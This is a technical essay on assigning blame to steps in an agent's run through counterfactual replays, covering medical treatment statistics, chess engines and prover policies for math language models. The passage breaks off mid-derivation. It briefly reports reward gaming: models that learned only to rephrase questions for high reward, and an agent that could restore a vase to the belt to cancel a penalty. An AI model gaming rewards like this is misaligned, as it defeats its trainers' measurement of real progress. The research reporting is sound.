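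Optimal continuation assigns the loss to the step that missed the last chance of repair, even though that step may look harmless in the log. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file at step 5, and the backup expires after step 20. An ideal agent taking over after any step from 5 to 19 would restore the file in time, so neither the deletion nor ignoring the backup at steps 6 to 19 receives any of the loss. All of it goes to step 20, where the agent was writing a summary. If this agent never looks for backups, a replay with own-policy continuation assigns the loss to the deletion instead.

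Good later actions can largely repair an early mistake. In the household tasks of *PivotOPD*, forcing the best action on the two turns after the first pivotal mistake helped almost as much as correcting the mistake, so a method that assumes optimal continuation would probably attribute little of the failure to that mistake.

All this requires the best policy, or a good approximation of it. In a small simulation with known probabilities, we can compute it by working backwards from the last step. For the household tasks, a program can supply the best next action. For a real back office or a web browser, an investigator would normally have to use a stronger agent, and anything that agent misses then affects the verdict. If it also overlooks the backup, the deletion looks irreparable again. A negative loss is a warning sign. It means that the recorded action does better than the one the stronger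 agent would have chosen, even with the stronger agent continuing after both, so the stronger agent's policy is not optimal.

### Best on average or best in hindsight?

The best action can be the one with the best average outcome, or the one that would have done best with the luck of this particular run. Lally and colleagues give a small example in which the two differ. An agent in state 0 chooses between two actions, which we can call A and B:

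| | Stays in state 0 (reward 0) | Reaches state 1 (reward 2) | Reaches state 2 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.40 |
| Action B | 8% | 10% | 82% | 1.02 |

On average, A is better. But if the agent took A and stayed in state 0, then with the same luck A would fail again and earn nothing. Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability, which rules out B leading to state 1, because B makes that state much less likely relative to state 0. B might still have led to state 2. The chance of this is between 20 and 82 per cent across all the causal models that meet their conditions, and about 38 per cent under the Gumbel-max model. B is therefore better in hindsight in all of these models, although the exact gain is uncertain.

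An agent that always takes A follows the best possible policy, yet a review in hindsight would fault it in one run out of ten. This is a general problem. Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome after action $a$, and let the recorded run $\tau$ vary over everything the optimal agent might experience. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a)\mid\tau\,]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,Y(a)\,].$$

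On the left-hand side, the reviewer chooses after seeing how the run went, while the agent had to choose before. With the Gumbel-max model, the example gives about 1.44 on the left and 1.40 on the right. The difference of 0.04 comes from the reviewer knowing more, so it is not evidence that the agent made a mistake.

The simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues show how easy it is to improve on a run in hindsight. Their simulated agent took the optimal action with probability 0.95 at each of 20 steps, so about 36 per cent of its runs should contain no deviation from the optimal policy. Their method still found a better alternative for every run. They note that actions chosen by an optimal policy can be suboptimal in retrospect.

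The best policy in hindsight also depends on the causal model. Lally and colleagues therefore choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all compatible models. In a sepsis simulation, its average worst-case value was 1,660, compared with −85 for the policy that is best under the Gumbel-max model. Their policy was expected to score higher because it is designed to maximize this value.

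The cautious policy often repeats what the agent did. In a grid world where moves often go astray, it departs from the recorded run only if it can guarantee a higher reward. An investigator who uses it will find fewer faults, because it favors the recorded action when the effect of a change is uncertain. For one catastrophic sepsis run, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the cautious one, but neither reliably improved on the recorded run.

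### The best run with at most k changes

Replacing every action after the changed step can produce a run that barely resembles the original. A therapist who is told to act differently in all twenty sessions learns little about what went wrong. This is why Tsirtsis and colleagues allow at most $k$ changes.

The refund run scores 0 with no changes. With one change, the best choice is to ask a colleague at step 2, which scores 6. Handing the case over scores 5, and reading the document but still guessing scores 3. With two changes, the agent can read the document and apply it, which scores 10. We would therefore blame only the guess if we allowed one change, but both steps if we allowed two.

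With $k = 1$, the method is recorded continuation plus a search for the best step to change and the best replacement for it. A larger $k$ allows changes that depend on one another, such as reading the document and then applying it.

Trying every combination would take too long, so Tsirtsis and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves the end of the run first and works backwards. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the best expected reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps left and at most $c$ changes still allowed. If the recorded action at that point is $a_{T-r}$, then for $c > 0$

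$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{ g(s, a_{T-r}, c),\ \max_{a \ne a_{T-r}} g(s, a, c-1) \Big\},$$

$$g(s,a,c) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_{\tau}(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s', r-1, c).$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $P_{\tau}$ gives the probability of each next state given the luck inferred from the recorded run. The agent can take the recorded action and keep all its remaining changes, or use one change to take the best alternative. Once $c$ reaches 0, only the recorded action is available. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the policy with the highest expected outcome within the limit on changes.

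For $n$ states, $m$ actions, $T$ steps and at most $k$ changes, the work grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$. With 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and $k = 3$, that product is 16,500, whereas there are about 1.16 million action sequences with at most three changes. Inferring the luck is slower, and took about a minute per recorded run in the larger simulation, which had 20 states.

They applied the method to 73 patients with mild to moderate depression who had attended 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-point scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. At each level of severity, the method could use only themes that a therapist in the data had tried at that level, so "best" here means the best among the choices therapists had made.

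Other themes would have made little difference for most patients. They would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3 per cent for a fifth of patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that most therapists chose almost optimally. Another possible explanation is that the method missed better choices because a five-point scale leaves out much of what makes a theme suitable.

They examined one patient whose expected outcome improved by 9.5 per cent with three changes. The changes were concentrated at steps 10, 13 and 16, and the patient began to get worse at step 10 after signs of recovery. The method recommended replacing some sessions on restructuring negative thoughts with sessions on behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts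 is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

One expert's agreement about one patient is limited support. The therapists also knew things about their patients that the severity score does not capture. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis experiment, missing information of this kind made a worse treatment policy look better. Tsirtsis and colleagues warn that their results do not suggest malpractice.

### When the changed run leaves the record behind

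A same-luck replay is specific to one patient only as long as the record contains information about that patient's luck in the changed run. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* that the record can stop providing this information after a few steps. They also object that a limit on changes forces the replay to use recorded actions in states where they may not be sensible.

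In the Gumbel-max model, the recorded step gives information only about the random bonuses of the states that could have followed it. If the changed run reaches a state that none of them can follow, the replay draws from the ordinary probabilities. The result is then an average over all patients in that state, although the investigator may present it as what would have happened to this patient.

Kazemi and colleagues therefore require the changed run to stay near the record. At every point, it must be able to return within a set number of steps to a state and action for which the record is informative. Their algorithm removes all actions that could break this rule, then finds the best policy that uses only the remaining actions and still respects a limit on the number of changes.

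Requiring the changed run to stay close to the recorded one can rule out the best repair. In one example, the recorded agent crosses a grid and falls into a dangerous square at step 3. No improvement is possible if the changed run must be able to return to the recorded path within six steps, but a limit of seven lets it reach the goal. In a simulated epidemic with nine healthy people and one infected person, the recorded agent does nothing for seven steps. Without the return requirement, the best change is to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ends the epidemic.

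Someone reviewing the epidemic should surely learn this, even though the record has no influence on the run that follows. With nobody left to infect others, the outcome no longer depends on chance. Departing from the record is a problem only if chance still affects the outcome and we want an answer about this particular case.

The test for influence is also crude, because it counts a single shared next state as enough, however unlikely that state is. And the loss of influence comes partly from the Gumbel-max model itself. Suppose an unrecorded storm causes the traffic jam on the driver's way to the airport. It would probably delay the train too. But driving and taking the train lead to different next states, so the model treats the jam as uninformative about the train. Without that model, the bounds that Lally and colleagues derive for such cases are usually wide. The record might contain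 a lot of information about the changed run, but we can't determine what it is from the ordinary probabilities alone.

*Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making* (Tsirtsis, 2025) extends the search for alternative runs to continuous states, such as exact measurements of a patient's condition. It uses models in which each next state corresponds to exactly one value of the luck. The record determines the luck completely only because the models assume this.

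### Strong play and likely play in chess

When chess players check a game with an engine, a program that searches for the strongest move, the engine evaluates each move by the position it leads to if both sides play well afterwards. The continuation therefore includes the opponent's replies as well as the player's own moves. A move can count as a blunder because of a reply that no opponent at the player's level would find.

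For chess positions with only a few pieces, we can compute the optimal continuation exactly. *Tablebases* list the result of every such position under perfect play by both sides. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to label a move as an error if and only if it worsens that result for the player who makes it. For most other positions, neither people nor engines can determine the perfect-play result.

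Even the exact result is a coarse measure, because it can only be a win, a draw or a loss. A move that turns an easy win into an extremely difficult one is not an error under this definition, because a perfect player could still win, but a human player may well lose after making it.

In ordinary positions, players rely on estimates. The chess engine Stockfish scales its evaluations so that +1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, while 0.0 means that a draw is almost certain and that a win and a loss are equally likely. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, which converts evaluations into chances of a win, draw or loss, the 50 per cent applies when the engine plays against itself from move 32 at a particular time limit. The evaluation is therefore the value of a position with Stockfish as the continuation policy on both sides, standing in for perfect play.

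Human results can differ systematically from engine evaluations. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) identifies chess positions that engines rate as equal but where one side does better than expected in human games. The same pattern appears in separate groups of players, so it is unlikely to be chance. The comparison accounts for White's average score of about 54 per cent as the side that moves first.

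*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) measures a similar difference between an engine set to a rating of 1500 and human players rated 1500 to 1520 on the website Lichess, from positions of equal expected score. The humans scored about 0.08 less on average, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The gap was somewhat larger later in the game and with bigger advantages, where exact calculation matters most. The two ratings may not be on the same scale, so part of the gap could be a difference in strength.

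To judge a move by what players of a certain level would do next, we need a model of those players. A weakened engine is a poor substitute because it can win as many games as a weak player and still make quite different mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the human-move model Maia, tested versions of Stockfish that search only a limited number of moves ahead. The version limited to depth 15 matched human moves most often, but the one limited to depth 1 matched them more often than the one limited to depth 5.

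Maia and its successors instead predict the moves of human players, taking their skill into account. For a single game by an unknown player, the investigator must first estimate the player's skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a separate model for each of seven skill groups and chooses between them based on each side's first eight moves. It chose the right group at most 31.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing if the groups are equally common.

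An engine's evaluation is also less useful to players who can't follow the moves behind it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) estimates how hard those moves are to follow in about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For beginners and intermediate players, the difficulty remained high across a wide range of evaluations, including positions that stronger players would find straightforward.

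The best move may change if a weaker player has to follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tests this in chess variants where a strong program partners with a weaker one. Agents designed for such partnerships did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. Near-optimal engines choose moves without accounting for a weaker partner who may have to play on from the resulting position.

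### How strong should the finisher be?

If the optimal policy is unknown, an investigator can let another agent finish the run and choose how strong that agent should be. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) studied this choice for language models that solve mathematics problems. They wanted to reward useful steps in training and search rather than assign blame, but both require measuring what each step contributes.

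They call the finishing agent the *prover policy*, $\mu$. The model that they want to improve, the base policy $\pi$, writes the steps, and the prover completes the solution from different points. A step's score is its advantage under the prover, which is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before it:

$$A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\mu}(s_t).$$

A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost anywhere. It corrects the base model's mistakes, and it still succeeds when the base model merely restates the question. Its chance of success stays close to 1, so every step scores about 0. A very weak prover fails whatever the base model wrote, so its chance of success stays near 0 and every step again scores about 0.

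Setlur and colleagues vary the strength of the prover by giving the base model $K$ attempts at completing each solution and keeping the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q^{\pi}$, and we can always recognize a correct answer, then

$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^{K}.$$

Suppose that on a hard problem, one attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time after a poor step and 3 per cent after a good one. On an easier problem, the figures are 20 and 50 per cent. More attempts change the difference as follows:

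| Attempts | Hard problem: poor step | Good step | Difference | Easier problem: poor step | Good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 7.5 | 59.0% | 93.8% | 34.7 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 62.3% | 34.8 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.1 |

With 32 attempts, we can distinguish the steps much better on the hard problem but can barely distinguish them on the easier one. The right strength for the continuation policy therefore depends on how hard the remaining task is for the agent.

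The prover also has to agree sufficiently with the base model about which steps help. A step may be excellent for a prover that knows an advanced theorem and useless for a model that can't apply it. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from a training update grows with

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

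The variance measures how well the prover separates the steps that the base model might take. The other term becomes negative if the prover tends to score steps higher when they are bad for the base model. Setlur and colleagues call a prover *complementary* if it separates the steps well and doesn't disagree with the base model too much. A complementary prover may even be weaker than the base model.

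They first tested this on an artificial task in which a program has to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. A single number set the strength of each policy, and the base policy started at 5. Provers helped only at strengths between 8 and 15. Outside that range, nearly all advantages were close to 0.

For real problems, running a prover from every step takes a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues trained language models called *process advantage verifiers* to predict the advantages from a sample of completed solutions. With a small budget, sampling many different partial solutions worked better than completing each one many times. With a larger budget, extra completions helped more because they made the estimates less noisy. An investigator who replays a long run must similarly choose between testing more steps and testing each step more often.

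They trained verifiers for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. When the models used the verifiers to choose between partial solutions, accuracy was more than 8 per cent higher than with a verifier that scored only complete solutions. When the two smaller models were trained with the verifiers' scores as rewards, accuracy was more than 7 per cent higher than with rewards for the final answer alone, and training needed about a sixth of the samples.

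The strongest prover was often not the best choice. For the smallest model, a prover given 4 attempts worked better than one given 2 or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more from using the 9-billion-parameter model as a prover than from using itself. In training, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, although they soon became stronger than it.

When the reward was the prover's chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, models trained with strong provers learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after that, so the models received a high reward without making any progress.

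The strength of the finisher matters for blame too, but a strong finisher can still be informative if some actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong order at step 4 and refunds it at step 5, and the refund cannot be undone. Three finishers might have these chances of completing the task correctly:

| | Weak finisher | Intermediate finisher | Strong finisher |
|---|---|---|---|
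| before step 4 | 2% | 60% | 99% |
| after the wrong lookup | 0% | 15% | 97% |
| after the refund | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the weak finisher, neither step seems to matter much. With the intermediate one, the lookup lowers the success rate by 45 percentage points and the refund lowers it by 15. The strong finisher would nearly always notice the wrong order, so the lookup lowers the rate by only 2 points, while the refund lowers it by 97. In written reasoning, a strong model can usually abandon a bad line of thought and start again, so a strong finisher may have no irreversible step like the refund to identify.

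A finisher that acts differently from the original agent can also lead to bad advice. In the refund example, a developer who relied on an optimal finisher would teach the agent to read the document every time. But after reading it, the agent would fill in the old template and do worse than if it had handed the case over.

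## What if a default or null policy takes over?

A default continuation leaves every decision after the change to one fixed rule. The assessment of the change then doesn't depend on the agent's bad habits, as it would if the agent's own policy continued the run, or on skills the agent may lack, as it would if an optimal policy did. Medical statisticians make this choice most openly because their formulas have to state it.

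### One treatment and then nothing

Patients on dialysis are often anaemic, and doctors give them erythropoietin (EPO), which stimulates the production of red blood cells. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, use this drug to explain why the effect of an early dose is hard to isolate. Doctors typically give less EPO to patients with higher red-cell levels, so an early dose changes the later doses. If doctors keep adjusting doses as usual, the observed effect of the early dose includes the effect of those adjustments.

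The statistician James Robins removed that reaction by stopping later treatment in both arms. His *blip function* is the effect of one treatment followed by no further treatment, compared with no treatment from that stage on:

$$\text{blip}^{0}_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(a, 0, 0, \dots) - Y(0, 0, 0, \dots) \mid h,\ a\,\right].$$

Here $h$ is the patient's history before stage $t$, which both arms share, and $Y(\dots)$ is the outcome under the listed treatments from stage $t$ onwards, with 0 for no treatment. *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies Accounting for Time-Varying Covariates* (Dukes, Shahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the lasting effect of a single year in a small class on pupils' test scores.

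The average covers only patients who received treatment $a$. That suits questions of blame, where we want to know what a treatment did to the people who got it. But Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that we can't simply compare the blips of a high and a low dose, because the two doses may have gone to different kinds of patients. If the history contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, this problem disappears, and the blip is $Q^{0}(h,a) - Q^{0}(h,0)$, where the superscript 0 stands for no treatment as the continuation policy.

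Stopping treatment in both arms also requires weaker assumptions. According to Wang and Tom, we only need to assume that, among patients with the same history, the doctors' choice is unrelated to how the patients would do without later treatment. To study the best later treatment, we have to assume the choice is unrelated to how they would do under every possible course of later treatment.

### A drug that is useless without surgery

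Suppose a drug shrinks a tumour but does nothing else for the patient. Surgery helps if the tumour is small and does some harm if it is large. The figures below are invented and show survival in months.

| | No surgery | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| no drug | 20 | 16 |
| drug | 20 | 50 |

If no treatment follows, patients live 20 months with or without the drug, so its blip is 20 − 20 = 0 and it looks useless. If the best treatment follows, a patient who had the drug goes on to surgery and lives 50 months, while a patient who didn't is better off without surgery and lives 20. The blip is then 50 − 20 = 30 months.

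The second figure is also a blip, but with optimal continuation:

$$\text{blip}^{*}_t(h,a) = Q^{*}(h,a) - Q^{*}(h,0).$$

Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, kept the optimal continuation but compared each treatment with the best one instead of with no treatment. This gives the per-step regret, $V^{*}(h) - Q^{*}(h,a)$, which medical statisticians call the regret function. Giving the drug has a regret of 0, and withholding it has a regret of 30. We can convert between the two measures in either direction:

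$$\text{regret}_t(h,a) = \max_b \text{blip}^{*}_t(h,b) - \text{blip}^{*}_t(h,a), \qquad \text{blip}^{*}_t(h,a) = \text{regret}_t(h,0) - \text{regret}_t(h,a).$$

This works only if the blip assumes optimal continuation. If we put Robins's original blip into the first formula, withholding the drug seems to have no regret.

The null continuation can also overvalue a treatment. Suppose an antibiotic cures an infection equally well today or tomorrow. If no treatment follows, today's dose gets credit for the whole cure. Under optimal continuation it gets no credit, because the doctor could still give the drug tomorrow. A null continuation therefore undervalues treatments that prepare the patient for later ones and overvalues treatments that a later one could replace.

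Murphy estimates regrets from patient records by assuming a mathematical form for them. For a drug dose, the regret might grow with the square of the distance from the best dose, since too little leaves the patient undertreated and too much is toxic. The method then estimates the best dose and how steeply the regret rises. It relies on doctors having treated patients with similar histories differently, because otherwise the records contain no other choices to compare.

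### What the blips and regrets add up to

Blips followed by no treatment have a convenient property. If we remove a patient's last treatment, then the one before it, and so on, the differences add up to the effect of the whole course:

$$Y(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_K) - Y(0, 0, \dots, 0) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \big[\,Y(a_1, \dots, a_t, 0, \dots) - Y(a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, 0, 0, \dots)\,\big].$$

Dukes and colleagues use the averaged version to estimate how a population would have done if nobody had received treatment. *DeepBlip* (2025), a machine-learning method for estimating treatment effects over time, also accumulates blips to recover outcomes.

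For a patient who had the drug and the surgery, the total is 50 − 20 = 30 months. Removing the surgery first takes away all 30 months, and then removing the drug takes away none. The surgeon gets all the credit, although the operation would have shortened the patient's life without the drug.

Blips with optimal continuation don't add up in this way. Because the drug and the surgery depend on each other, each is credited with 30 months, for a total of 60. *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques* nevertheless presents a patient's expected outcome as the outcome without treatment plus these blips. In the tumour example, that formula gives 20 + 30 + 30 = 80 months, but the patient lives only 50.

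Regrets do add up to the shortfall, as in the refund run, and Murphy also separates out the luck in a single patient's record:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \text{record}\,] = \text{best average outcome} + \text{luck} - \sum_t \text{regret}_t.$$

The luck term covers how ill the patient was at the start and every later surprise in their condition. It averages zero over all patients. A patient can therefore do very badly after faultless treatment, with a large negative luck term and no regret at any stage.

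### Naming the later rule

Nothing in these formulas requires the later rule to be either "no treatment" or "the best treatment". In 2004, Robins introduced models with two rules. One rule, $d$, supplies the treatment we compare with at the examined stage, and the other, $g$, supplies all later treatments in both arms:

$$\text{effect}_t(h,a) = Q^{g}(h,a) - Q^{g}(h,d(h)).$$

If $d$ and $g$ are both no treatment, this is the original blip. If $d$ is no treatment and $g$ is optimal, it is the blip in Wang and Tom's formula for the best later treatment. If both are optimal, it is the negative of the regret.

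Dukes and colleagues likewise allow any rule for later treatment, such as continuing the previous treatment. A pupil placed in a small or large class then stays in classes of that size, so the estimated effect is that of a lasting change of policy instead of a single year's change.

The rule for later treatment can also depend on how the patient is doing. Murphy describes Fast Track, a programme to prevent behavioural problems in children at risk. Each semester, a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning. Families with a score of 8 or less got 16 home visits in the next semester, those with 9 to 16 got eight, and the rest got four. To find out what one semester's visits achieved, an investigator could use this rule to set all the later visits. Stopping the later visits would answer a different question, and under the rule every family kept getting at least four a semester.

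Sometimes the default is hidden in how the analyst codes the data. Dukes and colleagues study US states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Once a state expands Medicaid, the expansion stays in place, so no state had one year of expansion and then none. They code the treatment as 1 in the year expansion starts and 0 in every other year. The formula still sets all later treatments to 0, but 0 now means that no new expansion starts, so the existing one continues.

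If a treatment can stop and start again, the same coding also makes the two arms continue differently. In one arm, a zero after the first start means that treatment follows its usual pattern, which is own-policy continuation, while in the other arm treatment never starts. A reader who sees only the zeros in the formula could easily miss this difference.

### Replacing an agent's decisions with a default

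Researchers have also used default actions to identify which of a trained agent's decisions matter. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2021) conjectured that only a few of an agent's decisions do better than a simple default action. To find those decisions, they run the agent many times, each time randomly selecting a set of states in which it takes the default action. In all other states, the agent follows its own policy. A run passes if the total reward is high enough.

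They then rank the states by how closely the use of the default there goes with failure. The formulas come from software testing, where they help to locate faulty lines of code. One of them, the Ochiai score, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{F_s}{\sqrt{F \cdot N_s}},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of runs with the default in state $s$, $F_s$ is how many of those failed, and $F$ is the number of failures overall. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, and each of two states has the default in 50 runs. If 40 of those runs fail for the first state and 25 for the second, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5. The second state doesn't matter at all, since half the runs fail with or without the default there. The score is therefore useful for ranking states but doesn't measure the size of an effect.

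To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the agent's own decisions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default elsewhere. In grid worlds, a pole-balancing task and Atari games, these simplified policies could do about as well as the originals. Ranking states by how often the agent visits them worked less well. The agents were small game players, so the results are mainly of historical interest for debugging language-model agents. Later in 2021, *Causal Policy Ranking*, by McNamee and Chockler, used counterfactual reasoning to estimate the causal effect of each decision on the reward.

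The default is used differently here than in Robins's blip. It supplies the replacement action, while the continuation is a random mixture of the agent's policy and the default. If a default action does damage that the agent can repair in a later state, the action will look harmless in some runs, but not in those that also use the default in that later state. The ranking averages over all these runs.

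*Lazy-MDPs* (2022), by Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, builds the default into the decision process itself. At each step, the agent can leave the decision to a default policy at no charge, or pay a cost $\eta$ to choose for itself. The best agent takes control only if

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \eta > \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{default}}\big[\,Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q$ assumes that the agent also makes the best use of its option to take control later on. The steps where it pays are the ones that explain why it does better than the default. In Atari games, with random or previously trained policies as defaults, such agents reached competitive scores while taking control in only a limited set of states.

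In the refund example, the value of reading the document depends on the later steps. Reading gained nothing when the default policy took over for good, but a lazy agent can also apply the document, which scores 10 instead of the default's 6. If we subtract 1 point for each decision the agent makes itself, it keeps 8 points and takes control at both steps. If we subtract 3, it would keep only 4, so it leaves everything to the default. The number of steps that seem important therefore depends on the penalty we set.

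### Doing nothing as a baseline for side effects

Researchers who want agents to avoid side effects face a similar choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward if its actions make the world differ from a baseline. Their own measure of difference counts situations that have become harder to reach than in the baseline. They compare several baselines, two of which involve doing nothing:

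- Inaction from the start: the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- Stepwise inaction: the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing.

In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break unless someone moves it, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. If we penalize every difference from what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent is penalized for the rescued vase, because without the agent it would now be broken. The agent can remove the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

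With stepwise inaction, we instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step. Suppose the agent takes the vase off at step 1 and puts it back at step 5.

| Action | Vase right after the action, compared with doing nothing | Vase at the end, if the agent does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| takes the vase off the belt | whole in both arms | whole instead of broken |
| puts the vase back | whole in both arms | broken instead of whole |

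If we look only at the moment after each action, we miss the harm. Right after the agent puts the vase back, it is still whole. When it breaks a few steps later, the agent is doing nothing. The baseline also does nothing from the same state, with the vase about to fall, so no step is penalized for the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore continue both the agent's trajectory and the baseline with inaction for some time and compare the results. These *inaction rollouts* reveal the delayed effect at the step that caused it.

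A stepwise baseline with rollouts makes the same comparison as Robins's original blip: taking one action and then doing nothing, against doing nothing at all. Blips add up to the total effect, which also explains why the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the conveyor belt when the baseline is inaction from the start. If a whole vase counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, taking it off the belt has an effect of +1 and putting it back has an effect of −1. Comparing with inaction from the start measures only the total, which is 0, so the second act cancels the first. The stepwise baseline measures each act separately, so their effects can't cancel.

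Sometimes, though, we want the agent to undo an earlier effect. Suppose an agent has to open a door to carry out a parcel, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the rollout, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it was about to close it again. The baseline for the next step then includes the open door, so closing it doesn't reduce the penalty.

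In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. This could give the agent a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible, so they keep a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and leave out any future task that would not be achievable under it.

### Who decides what counts as the default?

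The main objection to a default is that it sets a standard of conduct, though it looks like a technical detail. If the default is inaction, an agent that does nothing can never be at fault, because replacing inaction with inaction changes nothing. A doctor who withholds both the drug and the surgery from the tumour patient has blips of 0 and 0. The regrets are 30 for withholding the drug and 0 for withholding the surgery, because surgery would by then have done harm. Anyone who thinks a doctor can be at fault for an omission has to reject the null default, or at least not rely on it alone.

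Inaction can also be disastrous. If a driver on the motorway lets go of the wheel, the car will crash whichever lane she chose a moment earlier, so under that continuation her choice of lane seems not to matter. Setlur and colleagues found this problem with very weak provers.

In other cases, doing nothing is impossible. A chess player can't pass, and Wang and Tom mention treatments that patients have to stay on once they have started. Even where doing nothing is possible, it may be so rare that we have no evidence about it. Estimating blips from records requires that some patients with each history went untreated, which Dukes and colleagues state as a formal condition. We can always run the null policy in a replay of a software agent, but most tasks will then remain unfinished.

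The word "default" is also ambiguous. In *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques*, a treatment of 0 can mean no treatment, a control or standard care. The same drug could have very different blips depending on which of these is used.

Defenders of default continuation can reply that we should choose a better default, such as what people customarily do, what is safe, or what an average agent does. Suppose a software agent takes a shop's payment system offline to install an urgent security fix. We want to know whether this was a mistake compared with leaving the system online. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

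| Default after the step | System taken offline | System left online | Effect of taking it offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| follow the company's standard procedure | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| hand over to an engineer | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| average agent (half do nothing, half follow the procedure) | 45 | 70 | −25 |

If the agent does nothing after this step, the shop can't take payments, and the step looks like a serious mistake. As with the open door, using the null policy means evaluating the first step of a plan as if the agent had abandoned the rest.

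Under the standard procedure, whoever finds the system offline installs the fix and restarts it, and whoever finds it online waits for the nightly maintenance, so taking it offline is slightly better. A customary default is the closest to how we judge professionals, since a malpractice claim also starts from a standard of care. But the default includes any faults in the custom. If the procedure were to restart the system without installing the fix, taking it offline would cause an outage without any benefit, and we would blame the agent for a step that makes sense under a better procedure.

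Handing over to an engineer is a realistic default for many software agents, and people can carry it out in practice. In this example, the engineer gets the same result from either situation, so the step has no effect under this default. A competent engineer fixes any mistake that can still be repaired, which hides its effect, much as a strong policy would if it finished the task. This default is useful for finding steps that cause problems the engineer can't fix.

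Using the average agent avoids having to pick one rule, but the result depends on which agents are in the sample. If nine out of ten agents followed the procedure, the scores would be 81 and 78, and taking the system offline would gain 3 points instead of losing 25, even though nothing about this agent or its run would have changed.

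## How do advantage and regret relate to these replays?

Many researchers score single actions by their advantage or their regret without mentioning replays at all. Yet both scores compare two replays from the same state, with the same continuation policy $c$ in each. The advantage is

$$A^{c}(s_t,a_t) = Q^{c}(s_t,a_t) - V^{c}(s_t).$$

The first term is the expected outcome if we keep the recorded action and then follow $c$. The second is the expected outcome if $c$ also chooses the action at step $t$. The replacement action comes from the continuation policy, so the investigator doesn't choose it separately.

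If $c$ is the agent's own policy, the advantage is the success rate of a placebo replay minus that of a redraw. If $c$ is the optimal policy, the advantage is the negative of the per-step regret.

### Accounting for the whole outcome

Advantages and luck add up to the difference between a run's outcome and the value of its starting state. To derive this, suppose the run collects rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$, which sum to the outcome $y$. Let $V^c$ and $Q^c$ count only the rewards still to come, so $V^c(s_T) = 0$. In the refund example, the only reward is the final score, so this definition doesn't change any of its values.

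First, we add up the changes in value from each state to the next. Every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^c(s_{t+1}) - V^c(s_t)\big] = V^c(s_T) - V^c(s_0) = -V^c(s_0).$$

Adding the rewards to both sides gives the difference we want to explain:

$$y - V^c(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\,r_t + V^c(s_{t+1}) - V^c(s_t)\,\big].$$

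Finally, we add and subtract $Q^c(s_t,a_t)$ inside each bracket:

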